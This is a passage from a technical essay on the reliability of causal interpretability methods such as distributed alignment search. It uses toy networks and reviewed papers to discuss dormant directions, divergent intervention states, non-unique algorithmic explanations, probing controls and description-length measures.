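DAS may be more reliable for locating a variable than for measuring the strength of its effect. Arora and colleagues followed two tasks through the training of Pythia-1B. In one, the model should continue "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" with "any", but should use "some" if the sentence begins with "The". In the finished model, information about the negation moves from "No" to "that", then to "has", and finally to "landed". DAS found an effect at every checkpoint, including the untrained model, so finding an effect didn't show whether the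 model had learned the task. But DAS and the probe largely agreed on which words mattered most in each layer.

### An idle unit and a dormant one

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), by Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda, describes one way a linear swap can mislead. A learned direction can combine one direction that tracks the variable but doesn't affect the output with a dormant direction that could affect the output but stays constant on ordinary inputs. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, swapping such a subspace changes the model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway rather than by controlling the intended feature.

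Three neurons are enough to show how this works. Let the input $x$ be 1 or −1, and let the network compute

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

with True as the answer if $y$ is positive and False if it is negative. The unit $h_1$ tracks $x$, but nothing reads it. The unit $h_2$ has a large output weight but is always 0. The answer comes from $h_3$.

Take $x = 1$ as the base and $x = -1$ as the source, so a successful swap should turn $y$ negative:

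| Direction swapped | Hidden state after the swap | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ alone | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ alone | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

In the last row, the source differs from the base by (−2, 0, −2). The part of this difference along the mixed direction is (−1, −1, 0), and adding it to the base gives (0, −1, 1). The difference in $h_1$ has therefore produced a change in $h_2$, which, unlike $h_1$, affects the output. The swap also works in reverse, so the mixed direction has an IIA of 100%, the same as $h_3$.

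The network still makes no mistakes if we set $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero on every input, but if we set $h_3$ to zero, $y$ is always 0 and the network can't answer.

DAS would not be neutral between these directions. For a direction $(a, b, c)$ of length 1, the swap changes $y$ by

$$(x_s - x_b)\,(a + c)\,(2b + c)$$

where $x_s$ and $x_b$ are the source and base inputs. The factor $a + c$ measures how well the direction picks up $x$, and $2b + c$ measures how strongly it moves the output. Their product is 1 for $h_3$ alone, but it reaches 2.08 at about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). If $y$ is the log-odds of True, this direction gives the correct answer, False, a probability of 96% after the swap, compared with 73% for $h_3$ alone. Both directions get every answer right, but the mixed one has a lower cross-entropy. Gradient descent would therefore bring in the dormant unit even though it had a perfect direction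 without it.

Similar geometry may explain the "dog" and "give" results, though Arora and colleagues don't draw this inference. Suppose one direction separates singular from plural and a perpendicular one raises "dog" relative to "give", with no need for the model to connect them. Intervening along a direction halfway between the two picks up part of the singular–plural difference and moves the hidden state along the "dog" direction by half that difference. Any feature that is linearly separable in the hidden state could drive any output that a linear change can produce.

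### Is the effect really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Geiger also co-wrote the original paper. According to Sutter and colleagues, the reply argues that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a subspace rather than a fundamental flaw, and that they depend on the definition of causality. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald also make the point about definitions in *What Is Causal About Causal Models and Representations?* (2025).

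The three-neuron network shows why the definition matters. Keep $h_3$ and rotate the other two coordinates by 45 degrees:

$$p = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad q = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt{2}} = -\frac{x}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y = \sqrt{2}\,p + \sqrt{2}\,q + h_3$$

No direction is dormant in these coordinates. Both $p$ and $q$ vary with $x$ and affect the output, but their effects cancel on every input. The misleading swap replaces $p$ and leaves $q$ unchanged, so their effects no longer cancel.

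If a cause is anything whose replacement changes the output in the predicted way, $p$ is a cause of the answer. But if we ask how $x$ reaches the output in an ordinary run, the natural answer is $h_3$, because the contributions of $p$ and $q$ add up to zero. DAS is useful because variables often lie along rotated directions, so we can't dismiss $p$ and $q$ as artificial just because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the real units.

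Deleting the learned direction is also an unreliable test of whether the network needs it. If we set $p$ to zero and leave $q$ alone, $y$ becomes 0 and the network fails, which would seem to confirm that it needs $p$. But if we delete $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, which removes both $p$ and $q$, the network works normally. Feucht and colleagues used this second kind of check when they zeroed whole neurons in Llama, and the loss of accuracy was evidence that the model needed those neurons.

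The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. A researcher who wants to control the network can use $p$, but one who wants to know how the network gets its answers would be misled by it. The disagreement is also partly empirical, since it depends on how often trained networks contain such directions and how often DAS picks them. The CausalGym scores show that DAS gets much of its effect from something other than the model's usual response to grammar, but they don't show whether the source is a dormant direction.

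### States that no input produces

A dormant direction is constant on ordinary inputs, so any change along it takes the network to a state that no input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and then examines unnatural states more generally. In the paper, a hidden state is divergent if it falls outside the natural states for the class it is supposed to belong to.

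Divergence is hard to avoid because a swap combines coordinates from two inputs. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre.

Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between natural states always produces another natural state only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values is itself natural. This is because one can build any combination by swapping in one coordinate at a time. A convex region of natural states, meaning one without holes or dents, meets this condition only if it is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

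The two-unit network for hierarchical equality meets this condition. After the 45-degree rotation, each coordinate is 1.41 or −1.41, and all four combinations occur. The three-neuron network doesn't meet it even for the correct swap, because replacing $h_3$ alone gives (1, 0, −1), whereas $h_1$ and $h_3$ are equal on every input.

Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered states for three methods to see how common this is. The first was Boundless DAS on the price-range task. The second added the average difference between two conditions to a hidden state in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The third replaced hidden states with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into features. They measured the gap with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods,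 the altered states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this difference doesn't by itself invalidate a method or its conclusions.

### When divergence matters

Changing a part of the hidden state that later layers don't use doesn't affect the output. If a later layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $\delta$ to the state doesn't change the result when $W\delta = 0$. Grant and colleagues consider such a change harmless to claims about the layer's overall computation. In the three-neuron network, (1, 0, −1) differs from the natural state (−1, 0, −1) only in $h_1$, which no later layer uses.

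Other changes are harmless because later layers don't depend on the exact value. If they use only the sign of a coordinate, a swap can leave it at 0.2 in a context where it would normally be 3 without changing the network's behaviour, even though that combination may never occur naturally.

Divergence does harm when it activates a pathway that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues built a small example with four activations feeding three ReLU units, whose sum decides between class A (positive) and class B (zero). The natural class A states activate either the first or the second ReLU unit, and never the third. A researcher then adds the average difference between the classes to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The sum rises from 0 to 0.5 and the network outputs A, as the researcher hoped. But the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, so the result provides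 no evidence about how the network normally recognises class A. (The same addition to the other class B state activates the first unit, as a natural class A state would.)

An unnatural state can also give the same output as natural states in one context and a different output in another. In an extended version of the example, the altered state gives class A until a separate context signal exceeds 0.75, and then gives a third class, C. Natural states don't give C until the signal exceeds 1.25. An experiment that kept the signal below 0.75 would not reveal the difference, and testing every context is rarely possible.

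Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. The misleading swap in the three-neuron network ended at (0, −1, 1), which differs from the natural state for $x = -1$ by (1, −1, 2). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so this difference changes the output by −2 + 2 = 0. By the matrix test, the swap is harmless to the overall computation. But Grant and colleagues warn that such a change can still undermine claims about individual activations and weights, and "$x$ reaches the output through this direction" is such a claim. So the matrix test can't detect the problem that Makelov and colleagues describe.

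### Training against divergence

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by adding a penalty to the DAS loss. For each swap, they use the algorithm to work out which values the variables should have afterwards. They then find natural hidden states with those values and average them to get a target, $h_{CL}$. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h' - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h', h_{CL})$$

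where $h'$ is the hidden state after the swap. The first term is smaller when $h'$ is close to the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction.

On the price-range task, few natural examples had the required values, so Grant and colleagues generated an extra input for each swap. When they gave the penalty a small weight, the earth mover's distance fell and IIA did not drop. Two linear maps can therefore have the same IIA while one moves the network much further from its natural states.

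They also tested the penalty on artificial hidden states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. Here they compared DAS with a map trained on a version of the penalty alone, applied only to the coordinates that hold variables:

| Training | Earth mover's distance | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DAS loss | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Penalty alone | 0.007 | 0.999 |

The penalised maps also transferred better to new data when Grant and colleagues trained maps on closely spaced classes and tested them on widely spaced ones, and vice versa. Across 30 trained maps, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes, with IIA falling by about 3.4 points for each 0.1 increase in divergence.

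These gains come from a simple artificial task, and a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that silent pathways stay inactive, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. Also, a target made by averaging natural states can itself be unnatural. In Grant and colleagues' ReLU example, the two natural class A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and their average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This average activates none of the three units, so the network doesn't put it in class A.

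### Would natural states block the triviality proof?

The lookup maps behind Theorem 1 send every mixed point to a hidden state that no input produces. One possible remedy is therefore to accept an alignment map only if its swaps stay near natural states. Grant and colleagues mention the theorem but study only linear maps. The answer below is an unpublished inference from the two papers.

Requiring patched states to stay near natural ones doesn't rule out a lookup map. In the AND network, the lookup map for the algorithm that copies $a$ needed three mixed points to give True and nine to give False. The earlier version sent them to places such as (2, 1) and (−9, 0), but nearer points also work. The natural state for (1, 1) is (0.60, 1.28), so the three True points can go to (0.60, 1.29), (0.60, 1.30) and (0.60, 1.31), whose sums all exceed 1.8. The other nine can go to (0.01, 0), (0.02, 0)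 and so on up to (0.09, 0), next to the natural state for (0, 0). All 16 swaps still succeed, and no patched state is more than 0.09 from a natural one.

A stricter limit wouldn't help, because the general proof only needs a small ball of hidden states that all give the required answer. The centre of the ball can be a natural state if some input has that answer and the network gives it without a tie. However small the ball is, it still contains enough unused points.

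Suppose we instead require every swap to end exactly at a natural state. This does exclude the lookup map, but other non-linear maps remain. The roundabout algorithm for AND computes $X$ = "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1" and outputs True if $a$ is 1 and $X$ is False. Give each natural hidden state the coordinates $(X, a)$:

| Input $(a, b)$ | Coordinates $(X, a)$ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
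| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | False |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | False |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | False |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | True |

All four combinations occur, so every swap of $X$ produces one of the four natural states. If $X$ comes from (0, 0) and the base is (1, 0), the new coordinates are (0, 1), which belong to the input (1, 1). The network outputs True, as the algorithm requires. The other swaps succeed for the same reason, so the roundabout algorithm passes with an IIA of 1.

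Hierarchical equality with 0/1 items has the same weakness. An alignment map can use one coordinate for $B_1$, one for $B_2$, and a third for items 1 and 3 together. Each combination of values then belongs to exactly one of the 16 inputs. Any network that solves the task and keeps these inputs distinct therefore passes for $B_1$ and $B_2$, and the interventions never take it outside its natural states. It also passes for the algorithm that copies item 1 if the map instead uses one coordinate for that item and another for the remaining three.

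The exact requirement rules out some algorithms for reasons unrelated to how the network works. In the task with three pairs, And-Or-And computes "$E_1$ and $E_2$" and "$E_2$ and $E_3$". Suppose a layer has one hidden state for each of the eight combinations of $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$. Each inner variable is true in two of the eight, and both are true in one. If swaps always ended at natural states, the two variables would have to vary independently, so both would be true in $8 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = 0.5$ combinations rather than one. And-Or-And therefore fails under every map.

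And-Or passes because $E_2$ varies independently of the pair $(E_1, E_3)$. The exact requirement would therefore favour And-Or even in a network trained to use And-Or-And, as long as the layer kept enough information about the input to distinguish the eight combinations.

These arguments concern which maps exist. A penalty on divergence might still make it harder for a reversible network to learn a misleading map from a limited number of examples, but the experiments with linear maps can't show whether it does.

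## Does a high score single out one algorithm?

Several algorithms can reach an IIA of 1 on the same network even when the alignment map only assigns whole neurons to variables. The unrestricted maps of Theorem 1 allow every algorithm to reach that score.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined whether a high score singles out one algorithm, using the idea of identifiability from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if only one algorithm meets the criteria for a valid explanation. They trained very small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all True or False, so that they could list and check every candidate explanation.

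Researchers have tested two strategies for explaining a network's behaviour, and neither gave a unique result. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what it computes. The second is to start from an algorithm and search for places in the network that hold its variables, as in an IIA test. With the first strategy, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. With the second, several algorithms aligned with the same network, and a single algorithm aligned with several subspaces.

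According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, such exhaustive searches also find many incompatible explanations for random networks. Keeping only the circuits that are both faithful and minimal still leaves many incompatible ones.

### Three ways to compare four items

A layer that only copies its input shows how this can happen. Suppose the task is hierarchical equality with 0/1 items, the layer copies the four items into four units, and the later layers get the answer right in some way we don't know. The answer is True exactly when the number of ones is even, so an algorithm that uses any pairing of the items gives the right answer.

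Let the base be (0, 0, 0, 1) and the source (0, 1, 1, 1). To swap a comparison, we swap the two units that hold its items:

| Pairs the algorithm compares | Units swapped | State after the swap | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 1 and 2 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | True | True |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 1 and 3 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | True | True |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 1 and 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | False | False |

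The same holds for every base and source, so all three algorithms score 1, although the layer hasn't computed any comparison. The input layer of any correct network is of this kind.

An algorithm's inner variable can also be whether the number of ones in any chosen group of items is even, with the rest left to the last step. Four items allow 15 such variables, counting the single items and the final answer, and ten items allow 1,023. All of them pass in a layer that copies its input, so at least in this example the number of passing variables roughly doubles with each extra item.

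If the items are letters, only the first pairing still solves the task, though an algorithm that copies item 1 survives as well.

### Must the explanation be unique?

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether understanding a network requires a single explanation. If it does, the field needs stricter criteria than it has. But several explanations may serve equally well if they only have to help people predict and control the network.

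*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side but argues that a realist, who believes the network runs one true algorithm, has even more reason to care, because she needs evidence that singles it out. IIA alone doesn't provide that evidence, because it scores the hypothesis a researcher tests without comparing it to the ones she left out. The paper therefore recommends that when the evidence can't separate the explanations that fit, researchers report all of them instead of just the one their search returned.

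Preferring the simplest algorithm doesn't always single one out. The three pairings in the table are equally simple, since renumbering the items turns one into another. More varied interventions can help, because when at least one explanation fits exactly, adding tests can only remove explanations from the set that passes.

### Coarser algorithms and conflicting ones

Some of this multiplicity is harmless. The same algorithm may fit in several places, for instance when a variable passes unchanged through three layers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "alignment class" for a set of alignments that lead to the same interpretation, and "implementation" for a set of circuits that share an interpretation. Fitting in several places matters only if the claim is about location, as it was with the dormant direction in the three-neuron network.

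Two different algorithms can also both be true if one is a coarser version of the other. The left-equality algorithm is the both-equalities algorithm with $B_1$ as its only inner variable. Instead of storing the comparison of items 3 and 4 in $B_2$, it makes that comparison in its last step. A map that works for $B_1$ and $B_2$ therefore also works for left equality if we ignore the part assigned to $B_2$.

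The reverse also holds within one layer. Suppose every swap succeeds for left equality, with $y$ as the coordinates assigned to $B_1$ and $r$ as all the others. If we assign $r$ to $B_2$, moving $r$ from the source into the base produces the state $(y_b, r_s)$. Moving $y$ from the base into the source produces the same state, and we already know the network's output is correct there. So both-equalities passes too, and the same argument covers double swaps.

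So either both algorithms score perfectly or neither does. In the 16-unit networks of Geiger and colleagues, DAS gave both-equalities the higher score, but this is no reason to prefer it. With an intervention size of 8, $B_1$ gets half the layer and $B_2$ the other half, so DAS searched exactly the same maps for both algorithms.

But neither algorithm tells us whether $r$ holds the truth value of $B_2$ or just the raw items 3 and 4. Either would pass.

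This also explains how the three pairings can all score 1. Each is a coarser version of an algorithm that stores the four items and does all the computation later. We can reconcile them only by giving up the claim that the layer has compared anything. If one person says the layer has already compared items 1 and 2, and another says it has already compared items 1 and 3, at least one of them is claiming more than the swaps support.

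The two algorithms for the task with three pairs of items, And-Or-And and And-Or, are harder to reconcile. And-Or-And has the inner variables "$E_1$ and $E_2$" and "$E_2$ and $E_3$", while And-Or has $E_2$ and "$E_1$ or $E_3$". Neither is a coarser version of the other, because $E_2$ contributes to both variables in the first algorithm but is its own variable in the second.

Even so, one layer could satisfy both. Suppose it keeps two copies of $E_2$, and the later layers compute

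$$(E_1 \text{ and } E_2) \text{ or } (E_2' \text{ and } E_3)$$

where $E_2'$ is the second copy. For And-Or-And, we assign $E_1$ and $E_2$ to one variable, and $E_2'$ and $E_3$ to the other. For And-Or, we put the two copies together, and $E_1$ with $E_3$. Every swap succeeds under both assignments. A more detailed algorithm with four inner variables covers both cases, and it also predicts what happens when we replace only one copy of $E_2$, which And-Or can't do.

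Two perfect scores for rival algorithms are a reason to look for a more detailed algorithm behind both, not proof that the test has failed. In the network that Sutter and colleagues trained to use And-Or-And, though, linear maps did much worse for And-Or, so there is no sign of a separate copy of And-Or that they could isolate. The RevNet's flexibility better explains its near-perfect score for And-Or.

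### A relation that turned out to be two words

The distributed alignment search paper reports a variable that aligned perfectly but turned out to be decomposable. Geiger and colleagues trained a BERT model on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, with the word in one sentence more general than its counterpart in the other. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". With a negation the direction reverses, so "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't entail "The people are not playing instruments".

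The natural algorithm has two inner variables: whether the first word entails the second, and whether the sentences contain a negation. The answer is the relation between the words, reversed if there is a negation. DAS looked for these variables in the vector of the special token from which BERT makes its classification. These are the scores in layer 9, on the training data:

| Inner variables | Size 64 | Size 128 | Size 256 |
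|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation and negation | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Word relation only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity of one word | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Identity of one word, inside the subspace for the relation | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The third row casts doubt on the conclusion, suggested by the first two rows alone, that BERT has computed how the two words relate by layer 9. An algorithm that stores a word and leaves the comparison for later does almost as well.

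The last row comes from a further test. Geiger and colleagues froze the rotation that had isolated the word relation, then trained a second rotation inside the resulting subspace, using half of its dimensions and the labels of the word-identity algorithm. If the subspace held only the relation, the second rotation should not be able to isolate a word's identity. It scored up to 0.98, and they concluded that the apparent relation was a "data structure" of two word identities. The same test had stayed at chance on hierarchical equality.

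The original alignment was correct in that swapping both words together does swap their relation, just as swapping two copied items swaps whether they are equal. But this does not show that the comparison had already taken place.

The 0.98 is somewhat weaker evidence for the two words than it appears. Geiger and colleagues tested only one of them (the premise word according to the main text, the hypothesis word according to the appendix), so we can only infer that the other is present. They also avoided unclear pairs such as "car" and "tree" by swapping in only words that were more general or more specific than the premise word. Suppose the source pair is "dog" and "animal", and we move "animal" into a sentence pair about a cat. "Animal" is more general than both "dog" and "cat", so a subspace that held only the relation would also give the right answer.

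A stricter test would use sources for which the two accounts predict different answers. "Dog" is more general than "poodle" but more specific than "animal". If we move "dog" from a pair with "poodle" into a pair with "animal", the answer will depend on whether we moved a stored word or a stored relation.

The negative result on hierarchical equality has the opposite weakness, since a search can miss a map that exists. The unrestricted search for 128 dimensions probably did miss one, because it scored 0.93 while a search for 128 dimensions inside the 256-dimensional subspace scored 0.98. The unrestricted search could have chosen those same dimensions.

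### The puzzle of the two equal inputs

The examples so far concern what a layer has computed. A high score can also occur despite a mistake about which input matters. The LessWrong post mentioned earlier, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, makes this point with a five-variable model.

The inner variable $X_3$ copies the input $X_1$, and the output $X_5$ copies $X_3$. Neither the other inner variable, $X_4$, nor the second input, $X_2$, affects the output. The only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

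The proposed algorithm is a chain, $Y_1 \to Y_2 \to Y_3$, in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$. The translation correctly matches $Y_2$ with $X_3$ and $Y_3$ with $X_5$, but it matches $Y_1$ with $X_2$, the input that has no effect.

The definition requires the two models to agree on both inputs, with or without an intervention on the inner variable, and they do. Suppose the input is (0, 0) and we set $Y_2$ to 1. The chain gives (0, 1, 1). In the model, we set $X_3$ to 1, which leaves $X_2$ at 0 and changes $X_5$ to 1. This also translates to (0, 1, 1). The other cases work the same way, so the chain is a valid abstraction even though it represents the wrong input as the cause. The post's author believes the formal definition in *Causal Abstraction* by Geiger and colleagues has the same problem.

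One commenter replied that any abstraction can fail on a new input, as this one does on (1, 0). For any finite set of inputs, we can construct a second model that matches the first on all of them but differs on the next one. Testing an abstraction on the original set can't rule this out, so every claim that an abstraction holds depends on an assumption about the inputs.

The author agreed and found this unsurprising, but said the puzzle was about something else. The commenter's construction changes how the model works outside the tested range. In the puzzle, the model stays the same, and the chain is a wrong description of it even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), which the failure on (1, 0) only reveals.

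Another commenter accepted that reading but wanted to keep explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, as long as the condition, here $X_1 = X_2$, is stated. The author answered that the condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the explanation good. This seems right, because the chain still traces the output to $X_2$ even with the condition attached.

The extra demands that Geiger and colleagues place on explanations partly answer this. One is that the system should handle an open-ended range of inputs with the same template, and two inputs fall far short of that. But the definition of abstraction doesn't include this demand, so the author's point about the definition still holds.

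The puzzle is easiest to resolve when a researcher can vary the inputs independently. She can run the network on (1, 0) even if her dataset doesn't contain it, and a single run would refute the chain. If two properties of the input can't be separated, say because every red item is also a circle, she can claim only that the network responds to one, the other, or both.

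## What can keep the test informative when maps may be non-linear?

Researchers had a similar debate about probes a few years before the one about alignment maps. A flexible enough probe can learn to compute a variable itself, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network. In 2019 and 2020, researchers proposed correcting for this by measuring memorisation, complexity or description length. Those proposals don't cover interventions, so applying them to alignment maps takes some guesswork.

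### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. If "dog" gets label 7, it has label 7 in every sentence. A network has no reason to represent such labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The selectivity of a probe is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

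The correction can change a conclusion. On ELMo, an early language model, first-layer probes tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately than second-layer probes, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

An alignment map needs a control algorithm instead of a control label. For a True/False task, one could give each input $x$ a random bit $r(x)$ and let an inner variable $R$ hold it. The algorithm outputs the correct answer if $R$ equals the base's own bit, and the opposite answer otherwise. Without a swap the two are always equal, so the algorithm solves the task. With a swap, the answer flips whenever base and source have different bits. A researcher would train the same class of maps on both algorithms, test on new pairings of the training inputs, and compute

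$$S = \mathrm{IIA}(\text{proposed algorithm}) - \mathrm{IIA}(\text{control algorithm})$$

The unrestricted maps of Theorem 1 fit both algorithms perfectly, so their selectivity is zero. But the RevNets that Sutter and colleagues trained on hierarchical equality could memorise 1,000 swaps, though not 1.28 million, so they would probably fail a large control and look selective. The RevNets also scored almost perfectly for And-Or in the network trained to use And-Or-And. They would look just as selective there, because random labels detect memorisation and those maps had found a regularity.

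A rival algorithm is a better control for that problem, because it has as much regularity as the proposed one. But researchers have to choose the rival, just as they have to choose which items to label when they use random labels. The labels for a hundred names take only a hundred bits to memorise, whereas those for a million sentences take a million, so the same map could memorise the first set and not the second. The formula also doesn't specify how large $S$ has to be.

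### Accuracy against complexity

A basic fact of information theory limits what probing can show, as Pimentel and colleagues pointed out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). Let $V$ be a variable computed from the input $X$, and let $H$ be the hidden state. Then

$$I(V; H) \le I(V; X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. The two sides are equal if no two inputs share a hidden state. In such a network, every layer contains the full one bit about whether the first two items are equal (if the truth values are balanced). This is the same no-collision condition that lets an unrestricted map fit any algorithm. Layers can still differ in how hard the bit is to extract.

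A second paper from the same year, *Pareto Probing*, therefore scores accuracy and complexity together. For alignment maps, let $F(c)$ be the best IIA of any map whose complexity is at most $c$. The combined score, called the Pareto hypervolume, is the area under this curve, here divided by the largest complexity tried:

$$\frac{1}{C}\int_0^C F(c)\,dc$$

An algorithm that fits with simple maps scores higher than one that fits only with complex maps, even if both eventually reach an IIA of 1.

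The ranking depends on the complexity scale, though. Suppose algorithm A has an IIA of 0.9 at every level of map complexity, while algorithm B stays at 0.5 until the map has 1,000 parameters, then jumps to 1. On a linear scale up to 10,000 parameters, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.95. On a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, the jump comes three-quarters of the way along, so B scores only 0.625 and A ranks higher.

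Parameter count may also be the wrong measure of a map's complexity. By that measure, ordinary DAS on a large language model can be hundreds of times more complex than the RevNets that fitted hierarchical equality in every layer. Pimentel and colleagues considered several complexity measures for probes, including how well a probe can fit random labels. Whichever measure researchers pick, they still have to choose arbitrarily how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

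### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. They were responding to the finding that probes often score about as well on randomly initialised models as on trained ones.

In the version they call online coding, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The receiver trains a probe on the blocks received so far, and the sender uses that probe's predictions to compress the next block. For alignment maps, the labels would be the algorithm's answers after each swap:

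$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{i=t_j+1}^{t_{j+1}} \log_2 p_{\phi_j}(c_i)$$

- $K$ is the number of possible answers, and $S$ is the number of blocks.
- $t_j$ is the number of swaps in the first $j$ blocks.
- $\phi_j$ is the map trained on those swaps.
- $p_{\phi_j}(c_i)$ is the probability that the patched network gives the algorithm's answer $c_i$ to swap $i$.

Without a map, encoding the answers to 16,000 swaps with two possible answers each takes 16,000 bits. Suppose one map, after training on 1,000 swaps, assigns probability 0.99 to the right answer on new ones. It needs 1,000 bits for the first 1,000 swaps and about 217 for the rest. A second map stays at chance until it has been trained on 8,000 swaps, then matches the first, for a total of about 8,116 bits. Both maps end up with the same IIA, but the first compresses the answers 13-fold and the second only 2-fold.

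This could distinguish some cases that IIA can't. On the untrained 31M Pythia model, the RevNet's loss didn't drop until about step 6,000, so its description would have been long even though its final score was excellent.

Voita and Titov's other version, variational coding, charges for the map directly. It starts from a distribution $\alpha$ over maps, chosen before training, and ends with a distribution $\beta$ after it:

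$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\phi(c_i)$$

The first term measures how far training had to move the distribution. The choice of $\alpha$ determines which maps take few bits to describe, much as the choice of architecture and optimiser does in online coding. The mix of swaps also affects the code length, because pairs that leave the answer unchanged are easy to compress.

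A short description still doesn't show that the network itself performs the computation. In the earlier toy example, a single multiplication separated the two relations again, and a map could learn that multiplication quickly. Running the same procedure on an untrained network of the same shape helps, because any compression there can't come from what the network learned.

### What does a held-out test hold out?

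Geiger and colleagues would judge a map by its predictions about new behaviour, so a lot depends on what is new.

New pairs of familiar inputs are the weakest test, because a map can memorise the variable's value for each of $n$ inputs and still succeed on all $n^2$ pairings. New vocabulary is a stricter test, because the map has to handle words that were absent from its training. The RevNet failed this test on the untrained 410M model.

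New variants of a task change its wording or format in ways that shouldn't matter to the algorithm. For example, Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, learned linear subspaces for the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. They learned these in layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B on questions with letters as option labels, then changed the labels without retraining.

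With lowercase letters in both prompts, every swap succeeded. When the source had digits and the base had the original labels, 92.4–95.8% succeeded. When the base had digits and the source had the original labels, only 45.3–49.3% did, although the model answers 95.0% of digit-labelled questions correctly. So the subspace holds the position even when the source uses digits, but the model doesn't rely on that subspace alone to answer a digit-labelled question. Testing more questions in the original format would not have shown this.

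### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a variable located inside a language model to predict whether the model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt would be correct (*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*).

They studied five tasks: indirect object identification, the price-range task, facts about entities from RAVEL, multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and a task about unlearning Harry Potter content. For each task, they built a familiar setting and several altered ones, which changed irrelevant details, such as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign, or input values, such as replacing names with ones from another language. The models made more mistakes in the altered settings.

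Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts with an algorithm that other researchers had already proposed and a subspace $V$ found by DAS. To check a new prompt $x$, they move the contents of $V$ from $x$ into the model's runs on $k$ familiar prompts that it is known to answer correctly. They then ask how probable the model's own answer to $x$, written $\hat y(x)$, becomes in those runs:

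$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p\big(\hat y(x) \mid V \text{ from } x,\ \text{everything else from } b_i\big)$$

The answer should stay the same after the move if it depends only on $V$, but probably won't if it depends on something specific to the new prompt. The calculation doesn't require the correct answer to $x$. A second method, value probing, measures how clearly the contents of $V$ fall on one side of the boundary between the variable's possible values.

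Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence and with probes on hidden states chosen without causal evidence. They measured AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. In familiar settings, the causal methods did about as well as confidence or slightly better. In the altered settings, they outperformed the other methods, and counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines.

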